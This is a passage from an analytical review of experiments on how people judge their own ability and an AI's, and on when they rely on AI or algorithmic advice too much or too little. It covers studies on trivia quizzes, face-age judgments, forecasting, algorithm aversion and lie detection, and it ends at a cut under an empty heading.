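To find out whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them with people's expectations, as BERT predicted them. Let y be 1 if a model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the chance people give it of being correct. Each question then scores

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b).

The score is high when people expect right answers to be right and wrong answers to be wrong. The weight α reflects how costly mistakes are. With an α of 1, a user should rely on the AI whenever they are at least 50% sure it is right, and with an α of 99, only when they are at least 99% sure. The researchers then divided the total by the highest score possible for that model. The results for four of the models were:

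| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the highest score of all eight models when mistakes were penalized lightly and the lowest when they were penalized very heavily. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the most capable models, and so may use them on tasks the models get wrong.

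This conclusion is stronger than the figures justify. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. The scores imply that people gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions the models failed, with GPT-4 only a point or two higher. Dividing by the highest possible score also hides how many mistakes each model makes. Suppose one AI fails 10 questions out of 100, and people give it a 63% chance of being right on each of those. Another fails 50, and people give it a 61% chance on each. The first AI gets the lower score, but the second will mislead its users far more often.

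The expectations were also predictions, which BERT made from a survey about unnamed language models. People who knew they were using GPT-4 might have expected something else. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's best models fail far fewer of these questions. The proof still applies to any AI that makes some mistakes, but it doesn't show how often a better AI will leave its users worse off.

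### Carrying beliefs from one task to the next

People also carry their impressions of an AI from one task to another, even when the tasks have little in common. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 Americans used what looked like a single AI assistant for three tasks. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on planning a trip and 90% on questions about images. Participants did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order. On every trial, they decided whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

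People who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher, on average, at the start of the next. Part of this could be because some people tend to give higher ratings than others. But when the researchers left earlier beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's first estimates for the next. Differences in how generously people rate can't explain this result, because the order of the tasks was random.

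The researchers are too strict in treating this carry-over as an error on the grounds that a perfectly rational person would start afresh with an unrelated task. The same system was supposedly doing all three tasks, and a user who knows little about it can reasonably take good work on one as a sign of good work on another. The inference happened to be misleading in this experiment because the researchers had chosen very different accuracies for the tasks.

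Participants were also slow to change their minds within a task. Before each task, they said what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. The researchers used these replies to work out how firmly each person held their first estimate, and so how far each new result should move it. Suppose someone thinks the AI is 60% accurate, as firmly as if they had seen it answer nine questions. One wrong answer should lower their estimate to 54%. On average, participants moved only about half as far, which here would leave them at 57%. The true shortfall may be smaller, because errors in measuring how firmly people held their beliefs would also make them look slow to learn.

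A bad first impression can therefore outlast the task that caused it. Someone who begins with grammar, where the AI is usually wrong, may start the image questions with too little confidence in the AI and be slow to notice that it is now usually right. Until they notice, they will answer questions themselves that would have been better left to the AI.

Among participants with the same opinion of the AI, those with more confidence in their own ability were less likely to let it answer. A 10-point rise in someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy went with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and a 10-point rise in self-confidence with about 14% lower odds. This is what we would expect if people compare the AI with themselves, but the researchers didn't vary self-confidence at random. Confident participants may have been better at the tasks, or may have preferred to do things themselves.

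## Quizzes and reasoning problems: beliefs about one's own ability

People who consult a chatbot are often choosing between the AI and themselves, so H in the decision rule is their own chance of success. People who overrate themselves are therefore likely to turn down help they need, and people who underrate themselves are likely to accept help they would do better without. The hard-easy effect applies to these beliefs too, but Moore and Healy's quiz takers misjudged their own scores by less than other people's, so misjudging oneself probably leads to fewer wrong choices than misjudging others.

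### Oneself, another person and an AI on the same quiz

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 203 American online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics in January 2023. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an "AI system". The researchers picked language models that were about as accurate on each topic as the other people, so differences in accuracy can't explain why participants rated the two differently.

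A third of the participants saw no real scores. On average, they rated the AI 3.0 points out of 12 above themselves, and the other person only 0.8 points above. They overestimated the AI partly because the researchers had chosen weak models to match people's performance. Their expectation of a much stronger AI would be correct for most AI systems that answer trivia questions today.

The researchers modelled these estimates with the logistic curve that exam designers use: the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−θ), where θ is the player's ability minus the difficulty of the set. The model turns this chance into a score from 0 to 12, with some noise. The same formula can describe beliefs, with the ability and difficulty that a participant perceives in place of the real ones. The researchers compared three accounts of how participants judged the other player:

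- They assume the other player has their own ability and finds the same sets hard.
- They assume the other player has a different ability but finds the same sets hard.
- They judge the other player's ability and difficulties separately from their own.

In the second account, which amounts to human projection, participants judge difficulty by their own experience. Among participants who saw the real scores after every set, this account best predicted beliefs about other people, while the third account best predicted beliefs about AI. Among those who saw no scores, the second account best predicted beliefs about AI too. People may therefore start by assuming that an AI struggles where they do, and drop that assumption once they see its results. This is only weak evidence, however, because the second and third accounts fitted beliefs about AI almost equally well in both groups.

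Seeing the scores corrected only some of the participants' errors. They adjusted their estimates of the other player mostly within the first four to six sets, but after all 16 sets they still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. They learned even less about their own ability. Participants paired with a weak player, human or AI, outscored that player by about 3 points on average, yet at the end they still expected to score about the same as that player. Someone with these beliefs would see little reason to prefer their own answers to a weak AI's.

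*Believing vs. Achieving* (Spitzer and Holstein, 2026) examined similar beliefs but, unlike that experiment, had participants choose between themselves and the AI. The 240 American participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on age, education, occupation and working hours. They first rated their own ability and the AI's in general. Then, for each of 12 cases, they rated how well suited they and the AI were to it and, without seeing the AI's answer, decided whether to delegate it. Everyone later classified all 12 cases alone, so delegating saved no work. Participants are therefore unlikely to have delegated out of laziness or because they overestimated how much time the AI would save.

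General beliefs about ability partly carried over to individual cases. Among participants who received no further information, those who rated their own general ability 10 points higher rated themselves about 5.5 points higher on individual cases. For the AI, a 10-point difference in general ratings corresponded to a 4.7-point difference on individual cases. These participants also rated the AI higher on individual cases (75% on average) than in general (65%), while their ratings of themselves hardly differed (75% and 72%).

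Spitzer and Holstein call the gap between the general rating and the case ratings "AI optimism", which is a misleading name. The AI was 77% accurate, so if "well suited" means "likely to be correct", the general rating looks too low and the case ratings look about right. Participants also gave the two kinds of rating on different scales, which could produce a gap by itself.

Another group saw how accurate the AI was for different kinds of people, and their gap was too small to distinguish from chance. It was smaller because their general rating was higher, at 72%, not because they were more sceptical about single cases. A third group saw the same figures along with information about how incomes vary, and their gap was 8 points. It would be odd for extra information to bring back a bias that the accuracy figures had removed.

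### Do people who overrate themselves reject advice?

Participants in the income experiment were more likely to delegate a case when they rated their own ability on it below their general ability, and when they rated the AI higher. Among participants given no further information, delegation was linked nearly three times as strongly to their rating of themselves as to their rating of the AI. Among those who had seen the AI's accuracy, the two links were much closer in strength. This is good evidence that people compare the AI with themselves, although some may have decided whether to delegate first and then chosen ratings to match.

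However, participants were poor judges of which cases suited them. When they rated themselves higher than usual, the final answer was slightly less likely to be correct, whoever gave it.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested whether people who overrate themselves rely too little on AI. They focused on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. The 249 participants answered multiple-choice questions about short arguments, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

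| First six questions | Underrated their score | Judged it correctly | Overrated their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Took right advice after a wrong first answer | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |

The 101 people who overrated their scores switched least often and missed the most good advice. He and colleagues conclude that overrating oneself leads to underreliance, but rejecting good advice could also make people count as having overrated themselves, because it lowers their scores. Suppose two people both expect to get four questions right. One accepts good advice and gets five, while the other rejects it and gets three. The first counts as having underrated their score and the second as having overrated it, despite making the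 same estimate. Participants also made their estimates after seeing the advice, so the estimates partly reflect their opinion of the AI.

The third row of the table is also hard to explain by simple overconfidence. People who trust themselves too much should be good at resisting bad advice, but this group was the worst at it. They may just have been weak at the task or unlucky, and so likely to get fewer answers right than they expected.

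In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoided part of this problem by asking people how confident they were before showing them any advice. In their first study, 94 people judged 20 incomes with help from an AI that was 75% accurate. Participants whose confidence matched their accuracy less closely tended to have higher rates of both underreliance (a correlation of 0.40) and overreliance (0.34).

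These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The confidence measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so it can't show that overconfident people rejected advice and underconfident people accepted it. Both reliance measures also count any wrong final answer, whether or not the advice influenced it. Someone who is bad at judging incomes will tend to score poorly on all three measures.

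### Who gains from an AI's help

A better test measures self-knowledge on one set of tasks and reliance on another. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) did this in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, using 160 photographs of faces, half of them showing people over 21. For each photograph, 732 Americans gave the percentage chance that the person was over 21. A random two-thirds of participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs and were told that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best. The other participants saw no AI estimates.

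The photographs without AI estimates gave two measures for each participant. *Ability* was the share of faces they correctly judged to be over or under 21. *Net confidence* was their average confidence minus that share, the same measure of overconfidence as in the older quiz experiments. Someone who gives a face a 30% chance of being over 21 counts as 70% confident that the person is not. The closer net confidence is to zero, the better calibrated the participant is.

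About 80% of people were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 10.6 points. People working alone got 65.5% of the faces right. Help from the AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points, but the AI was more accurate than 94% of the people, and two-thirds of those who used it would have done better by copying its answer every time.

Less able people gained more from the AI. Among people of equal ability, those who were better calibrated, meaning they judged their own accuracy better, also gained more. An improvement of one standard deviation in calibration added 1.4 points to the gain. People with low ability who knew it gained nearly 10 points, while able but poorly calibrated people gained about 3. Calibration made no clear difference among those who never saw the AI, so well-calibrated people were not just more careful in general.

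The mistakes also fit the decision rule's predictions. More confident people did relatively badly on faces that the AI got right, while less confident people did relatively badly on faces that it got wrong. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that people who overrate themselves tend to rely on AI too little, and people who underrate themselves tend to rely on it too much.

Caplin and colleagues then estimated what would happen to inequality if everyone judged themselves accurately. They measured inequality as the gap in predicted accuracy between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles. The gap was 5.84 points without AI and 3.86 with it, a fall of 34%. When they set everyone's net confidence to zero in their statistical model, the gap with AI was 2.30 points, 61% smaller than without AI.

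Perfect calibration would help the weaker half most because they were the most overconfident. This is partly arithmetic, since if everybody is 76% confident, those with the fewest right answers must be the most overconfident. Their overconfidence still puts them at a disadvantage, because they are the least aware that they need the AI even though they would gain the most from it.

The calculation assumes that people taught to judge themselves accurately would use an AI as well as people who already do. Caplin and colleagues didn't test this, because they measured calibration without trying to change it. Their measure also covers only a person's average confidence. Someone who is 65% confident about every face and right about 65% of them counts as perfectly calibrated, but can't tell which faces to leave to the AI.

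### Trying to correct people's self-beliefs

Two of the research teams tried to change people's beliefs about their own ability. In a study by He and colleagues, half of the participants completed a four-question tutorial between the first six questions and the last six. After each question, the tutorial revealed the correct answer and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. The AI got two of the four wrong. The other half answered the same questions without feedback.

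Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then taken the tutorial, the average error in estimating their own score fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The 50 who had overrated themselves seemed to use advice a little better afterwards. When they disagreed with the AI, they ended up with the correct answer 41% of the time, up from 27%, but this increase narrowly missed the strict significance threshold the researchers had set because they were running several tests.

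Among the 37 people who had underrated themselves, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. When their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their answer only 30% of the time, down from 72%. They switched to the AI's answers about as often as before, in 48% of disagreements compared with 47%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made these people overrate themselves, or that seeing the AI make mistakes made them reluctant to use it, but either would make them switch less often.

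Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation for much of this. People who score higher than they expected on six questions have often been lucky, and will usually do worse on the next six with or without a tutorial. People who score lower than they expected will tend to improve. People selected because they misjudged their scores will also, on average, make smaller errors the next time. To separate the tutorial's effect from luck, the researchers would have had to compare these people with others who misjudged themselves in the same way but got no feedback. When they compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no clear difference in accuracy on the last six questions. The tutorial may have harmed people who underrated themselves, but regression from a lucky first score would produce much the same drop.

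Ma and colleagues first tested three ways of improving people's confidence judgements, without any AI, on 241 new participants. One group had to say what might make their answer wrong. A second could bet up to ten coins on each answer. A third practised on 20 extra cases, saw the correct answers, and got a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. The first and third methods improved calibration, but betting didn't. Participants who got no help were the worst calibrated, yet they were more satisfied with their own confidence judgements than either of the groups that improved.

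The researchers then randomly assigned 117 people to receive the practice and feedback or not, and had them all judge 20 incomes with the AI's advice. The trained group was better calibrated and showed less underreliance, but no less overreliance. When people in this group disagreed with the AI, they more often went with the more confident judgment, whether it was their own or the AI's.

This study comes closest of any here to showing that a change in self-belief changes reliance, but the training also taught people about incomes. The trained group's first answers, before any advice, were 78% correct, which was better than both the untrained group and the AI. The researchers measured underreliance by counting wrong answers when the AI was right, and people who start with more right answers will automatically have fewer of these. The trained and untrained groups didn't differ clearly in how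 often they switched to the AI's answer, or in how often they ended up right after disagreeing with it. The training also changed the correct choice, because an AI with 75% accuracy is no longer the better option on average once people are 78% accurate.

Following whichever party is more confident can also lead to mistakes. In 13 of the 20 cases, the AI was either confident and right or unsure and wrong, and the trained group made fewer mistakes than the untrained one. In the other seven, the AI was either unsure but right or confident but wrong, and the trained group made more. Even a perfectly calibrated AI will produce such cases, since it should be right six times out of ten when it is 60% sure.

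### Quiz experts with AI teammates

Most participants in these experiments were online workers doing an unfamiliar task. By contrast, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams over 24 matches. Before each match, a team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The players knew their AI teammates only by nicknames and had to judge them by their results.

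In one part of each match, the humans agreed on an answer, saw their AI teammates' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. They would have scored less, 77.6%, by picking a correct AI answer whenever at least one teammate gave one. The question writers had aimed for questions that neither people nor AI would find easy alone, which gave them more room than usual to help each other.

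The teams seem to have recognized when they didn't know an answer. In about half the cases they had no answer or weren't confident, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. They failed to adopt a right answer from an AI in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped, and gave up a right answer of their own for a wrong one in 1.7%. Underreliance was more common than overreliance, but both were rare, with at most about 56 cases of the first and 24 of the second in 1,440 decisions.

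In the other part of the match, an AI teammate could answer on its own, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could silence it for the rest of the match. Overreliance was more common here, since 73% of the decisions to silence the AI came later than ideal. Another 18% came too early, and these errors were larger, averaging almost ten questions out of 20. The same experts could rely on AI too little when judging its answers and too much when deciding whether to let it answer on its own.

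Teams did worst when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other had the right one, failing to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But the team's answer has two votes to one in this case, so a sensible person with no attachment to it might well keep it.

The researchers recorded what players did but didn't ask them how accurate they thought they were or try to change that belief. The study therefore can't show whether the missed opportunities came from players overrating themselves or underrating the AI.

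### Harder and easier questions

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to an easy or hard version of a task. He et al. deliberately made their two sets of questions equally hard. Caplin et al. note that faces are harder to judge the closer the person is to 21, but they used only one set of ages, 16 to 19 and 23 to 26. The quiz teams' questions varied widely in difficulty for both people and AI, but the teams didn't measure players' self-confidence, so we can't tell whether players overrated themselves more on the hard ones.

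The difficulty of the faces may explain why so many people were overconfident. The hand-picked quiz questions in Juslin and colleagues' collection were about as hard as these faces, and people were about as overconfident on them. If the hard-easy effect holds here, many of the same people would be underconfident with much easier faces, and misjudging their own ability would make them follow the AI too much instead of too little.

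In the trivia experiment, however, when participants who saw no scores thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimates of other people too but expected the AI to do about as well as usual. When they thought they had done very well, they rated other players, human or AI, slightly below themselves. This resembles the pattern of overplacement on easy tasks and underplacement on hard ones, and it was strongest when the other player was an AI. The AI therefore looked most attractive on the sets that felt hardest. This suggests that people will rely on the AI too much on those sets if its accuracy drops as much as theirs does, whereas the hard-easy effect predicts too little reliance on hard tasks among people who know how accurate the AI is.

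## Estimates and forecasts: choosing between an algorithm, oneself and other people

Researchers who study forecasting use *algorithm aversion* to mean preferring a human's judgement to an equal or better one from an algorithm, and *algorithm appreciation* to mean preferring the algorithm's. Experiments have found both, but much of the conflict disappears once we account for whose judgement the algorithm's was compared with and what people had seen the algorithm do.

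### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to predict how well business students had done, as a percentile of their class. Participants saw eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for ten more students, and they earned $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

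Before choosing, one group saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out, another made 15 predictions and saw their own results, a third did both and a fourth did neither. People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it, even if it had outperformed them. Yet the model was the better choice in every group. Its predictions correlated at 0.53 with how the students did, compared with 0.16 for people's predictions. Three more studies produced the same pattern, including two about air travel in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

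Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Participants' estimates of how often the algorithm and the person would come within five percentiles of the correct answer suggest a more specific explanation. The true figures in the table come from the average bonuses.

| | Model | Oneself |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 18% | 14% |
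| Believed, after seeing no results | 47% | 37% |
| Believed, after seeing only one's own results | 48% | 27% |
| Believed, after seeing only the model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Believed, after seeing both | 37% | 32% |

Everyone greatly overrated both the model and themselves, as the hard-easy effect predicts for such a hard task. Seeing only the model's results brought people's beliefs about it 18 points closer to the truth but hardly changed their beliefs about themselves, so the model now looked worse by comparison. Their choices got worse because the two errors had largely cancelled out before, and only one had been corrected.

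This can't be the full explanation, because people who had seen both sets of results still rated the model slightly higher but were among the least likely to choose it. They gave these ratings after choosing, though, so they may have believed something else when they chose. Many people also seem to favour the human when they see little difference between the two. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

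### The same advice from an algorithm or from people

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move their estimates towards advice. Someone who guesses 140 pounds, hears 160 and changes their guess to 150 has moved halfway, which is a *weight on advice* of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1.

In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, then all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for those who thought it was other people's average guess. People also moved further toward advice they thought came from an algorithm when they predicted the chart positions of songs (37% versus 21%) and how much one stranger would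 like another on a date (38% versus 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because Logg and colleagues' participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also fairly willing to use the model before they saw how it performed.

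People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In another experiment, with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants that the human advice was one random person's guess, while the algorithm drew on 314 people's guesses. One stranger's guess is about as good as one's own, so it should get a weight of about 0.5, while advice based on 314 guesses should get a weight close to 1. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. They showed algorithm appreciation by giving the algorithm more weight, but they also underrelied on it, falling short of the ideal weight by 0.66, compared with 0.26 for the person.

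Experts relied less on advice than non-experts did. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions, three of them forecasts, to 70 national security professionals and 301 online workers. The professionals gave little weight to advice from an algorithm or other people, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'.

### Oneself or someone else

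Logg and colleagues also varied whether the alternative to an algorithm was another participant or oneself. They asked 403 people to choose whose estimate of a state's rank in air travel would determine their bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of people when the alternative was another participant, but by only 66% when it was their own estimate. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, at 3.8 and 3.7 on a five-point scale, but people's confidence in themselves averaged 2.9, compared with 2.5 for another participant.

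This fits the decision rule, since people who think more highly of the human should use the algorithm less. But people may also want to use their own judgement for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and one of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies suggests they do. In that study, 354 new participants chose between the model and someone from the first study.

| Believed rate, after seeing no results | Model | Human | Model's lead |
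|---|---|---|---|
| Human is oneself | 47% | 37% | 10 points |
| Human is another participant | 53% | 45% | 8 points |

People choosing between the model and another participant picked the model more often than people choosing between the model and themselves, even though they didn't believe its advantage in accuracy was any larger. Beliefs about accuracy therefore don't explain the difference, but a preference for one's own predictions would. The comparison is rough because the two groups took part in separate studies.

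The two research teams also got opposite results on whether people rate themselves above others, perhaps because they asked at different times. Logg and colleagues asked people before they tried the task, while Dietvorst and colleagues asked after people had made several difficult predictions. Moore and Healy's quiz takers likewise placed themselves below others only after a hard quiz.

### A chance of being exactly right

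People may also choose a human over an algorithm when they know the human is less accurate on average. Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed a reason in 2020, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, their business school. They suggested that people care more about the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 than about the difference between errors of 10 and 12. People may therefore accept a greater risk of a very bad forecast for a better chance of a perfect one.

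Suppose someone's dissatisfaction equals the square root of the error. An algorithm is always off by 4, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The person's average error is 5, so the algorithm is better on average. But average dissatisfaction is 2 with the algorithm and only about 1.6 with the person (half of √10), so someone who knows all these figures will still choose the person.

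It makes sense to choose a person over an algorithm that is better on average if only an exact forecast wins a prize and the person is more likely to make one. But Dietvorst and Bharti's participants would pay more for a forecaster with a better chance of being exactly right even when expected earnings were the same. In other experiments, participants relied on themselves more as outcomes became less predictable, although the algorithm always used the best possible strategy. They thought they were more likely than the algorithm to be exactly right, even when they accepted that it was better on average. Telling such people how accurate they and the algorithm are on average might not change their choice.

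People can also misjudge how often they will be exactly right. In the larger of Dietvorst and colleagues' air travel studies, with 1,036 people, participants got the exact rank for 4% of states and the model for 12%. Participants expected the model to be perfect more often than they would be, whatever results they had seen. Among those who expected this, 63% of people who hadn't seen the model's results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. The desire for a perfect forecast therefore can't explain why seeing the model's mistakes made these people less likely to choose it.

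### Harder photographs and easier targets

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) used three experiments with 1,500 people to test whether difficulty changes the preference for algorithms. Participants estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000. Each easy photograph was an enlarged quarter of a hard one. Participants then received advice and could change their estimate. The advice was described as either the average of 5,000 people's guesses or the output of an algorithm that had learned from 5,000 images.

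In the first experiment, people gave the algorithm's advice 0.11 more weight than the crowd's on easy photographs and about 0.14 more on hard ones. In all three experiments, this gap grew by about 0.04 from easy to hard photographs. That increase is small compared with the general effect of difficulty, since people in the first experiment gave even the crowd's advice 0.13 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones.

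This doesn't show that people rely on algorithms too much when tasks are hard. In the first two experiments, all the advice was correct, so the ideal weight was always 1 and moving closer to the advice always improved accuracy. Participants may also have reasoned that people's guesses get worse when there are more people to count, while a trained algorithm is less affected. Bogert and colleagues didn't ask participants how accurate they thought the crowd's advice was, so we can't tell whether they overrated or underrated it.

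In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. On easy photographs, people gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, especially when it came from an algorithm. On hard photographs, the estimates imply that they gave good and bad advice about the same weight. Some people therefore accepted bad advice from the algorithm, but they did much the same with bad advice from the crowd.

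One of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies instead made success easier without changing the task. All 206 participants saw their own and the model's results on the business student predictions. Some then earned $1 for each prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, some earned $1 for each prediction within five, and others earned more the smaller their average error. People with the easier target were more confident in their own predictions (3.2 compared with 2.7 out of 5) but not clearly more confident in the model's (2.8 and 2.7), and they chose the model less often. The model was still the better choice, so the easier target increased underreliance.

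Quiz takers who underrate people on easy questions would be expected to make the opposite mistake if they know how accurate the AI is. Here the easier target increased the success rate of both, but people seem to have credited mainly themselves. The researchers assigned the targets at random, so this is some of the better evidence that self-confidence affects reliance. However, they measured confidence after the choice, so some people may have adjusted their ratings to justify their choice.

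### Showing people both scores

If people misuse an algorithm because they misjudge how they compare with it, showing them their own score and the algorithm's should help. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adapting to the algorithm* with patterns of dots that drifted left or right. People working alone judged about 95% of the easy patterns correctly but only about 52% of the hard ones. The algorithm was 70% accurate on both, so the best strategy was to use it only for hard patterns. The researchers told participants how accurate the algorithm was on each kind of pattern.

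In one experiment, 162 students judging dot patterns could request the algorithm's answer after a one-second wait. They requested it for only 8% of the easy patterns. For hard patterns, students who had practised only on easy ones requested it 30% of the time. Those who had also practised on hard ones, and seen that they scored only 53%, requested it 40% of the time. The extra practice didn't make them better at judging the dots, unlike the training in Ma and colleagues' study, which improved people's performance. Learning how badly they did is a likely reason these students asked for more help. But regular reports of their scores during the test had no clear overall effect, and the researchers didn't ask students how accurate they thought they were.

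In the final experiment, 65 students saw their own scores and the algorithm's after each block of 80 patterns, separately for easy and hard ones. About half also read that they could get 70% of the hard patterns right by using the algorithm, and saw how much better or worse they would have done on hard patterns if they had always followed it. These students still requested help on only 56% of the hard patterns, where the algorithm was better than they were, while the other students requested it on 47%. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

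The experiment can't show how much the two scores helped, because every student saw them. Students also had little reason to use the algorithm every time. To earn the full bonus, they had to do well on the easy patterns but score above 65% on the hard ones in only two of the six blocks, and 50 of the 65 succeeded. In the earlier experiment, each correct answer was worth about one Australian cent, so waiting one second to raise the chance of success from 53% to 70% was worth less than a fifth of a cent. Some students also said they wanted to compete with the algorithm. They may have left it unused without any false belief about who was better.

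### The same performance under different names

Some recent experiments keep performance the same and change only its supposed source. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed people 24 records, each showing whether eight attempts succeeded or failed. The records supposedly came from AI models predicting share prices, from people doing the same, or from rolls of dice. After each record, participants said whether they would count on the next attempt to succeed.

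The 810 participants were more likely to count on a success after a mostly successful record than after a mostly unsuccessful one. The difference was 61 percentage points for human forecasters, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. The gap between human forecasters and AI was statistically significant in one analysis but not in another. Failures didn't count against AI more than against human forecasters, contrary to what we would expect if people are generally less forgiving of machines.

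But when participants then chose between a human and an AI for one more prediction, seeing AI's record seemed to put them off. About 82% of those who had seen the record of dice chose the AI, as did 82% of those who had seen that of human forecasters, but only 57% of those who had seen AI's. The 24 records contained equal numbers of successes and failures overall, which may have disappointed people who expected more from an AI. So people could judge AI's failures by the same standard as other failures and still turn away from AI because they had expected more from it. Some may have wanted a change, but then those who had seen human forecasters should have chosen the AI more often than those who had seen dice, and they did not.

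In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) told participants that human and AI advisers were equally accurate. Sixty Americans played an assistant doctor choosing between two illnesses. They saw one symptom and up to three diagnoses from human or AI clinicians, and were told that each piece of evidence was right 66.7% of the time.

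The researchers used participants' choices and confidence to estimate how much weight they gave each source, with 1 as the ideal. Participants gave human diagnoses a weight of 1.00, AI diagnoses 0.87 and the symptom 1.41. If both illnesses are initially equally likely, one piece of evidence should raise the chance of the illness it favours to 67%. The estimated weights imply about 67% for a human diagnosis, 65% for an AI diagnosis and 73% for the symptom. Participants favoured their own information, the symptom, far more than they favoured humans over AI.

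Zhong and colleagues attribute the small preference for humans to social influence, not to doubts about AI's accuracy. But they acknowledge that participants may not have believed the humans and the AI were equally accurate. In a second study, where the stated accuracies varied, the preference for humans disappeared.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, offers a way to separate beliefs about ability from a dislike of algorithms. In this model, the extra credit someone gives an answer because a human wrote it is

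w × (believed human ability − believed AI ability) + (dislike of AI − dislike of humans).

Precision is one divided by the variance. The weight w is the precision of the person's prior expectations divided by the sum of that precision and the precision of what the answer reveals. Suppose someone expects economists' answers to be 10 points better than a chatbot's. If what the answer reveals is as precise as their expectations, w is 0.5 and the economist gets 5 extra points. If it is nine times as precise, w is 0.1 and the economist gets 1 extra point. A dislike of AI worth 2 points would stay the same in both cases, so better information should remove most of a preference that comes from beliefs about ability but none of one that comes from dislike.

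Antoniou asked 349 people in Britain to judge whether answers to five economics questions were right. Some people got questions with clear mathematical answers, and others got questions that called for more judgement. Antoniou attributed the same answers to economists, to chatbots or to nobody. People didn't clearly favour the economists on either kind of question.

The experiment had about 70 people in each labelled group, so it could have missed a modest preference. On the mathematical questions, it ruled out only differences larger than about 15 percentage points in how often people accepted an answer. Antoniou varied how easy the answers were to judge but didn't tell participants how often economists or chatbots are right, so the experiment didn't test whether correcting beliefs about human performance changes how people treat AI.

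## Lie detection: a hard task for people

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they believed more than half of what they heard. If people misjudge this task as Moore and Healy's participants misjudged hard quizzes, they will overestimate other people's ability to spot lies and reject an AI that is better at it.

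People barely differ in their ability to detect lies, according to *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011). Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which the best individual scores were about 75%, no higher than lucky guessing would produce. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. But most of this research used short statements that the judges had no way to check. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues note in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) that careful questioning, or attention to how detailed a statement is, can raise accuracy to about 70%.

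### How good people think they are

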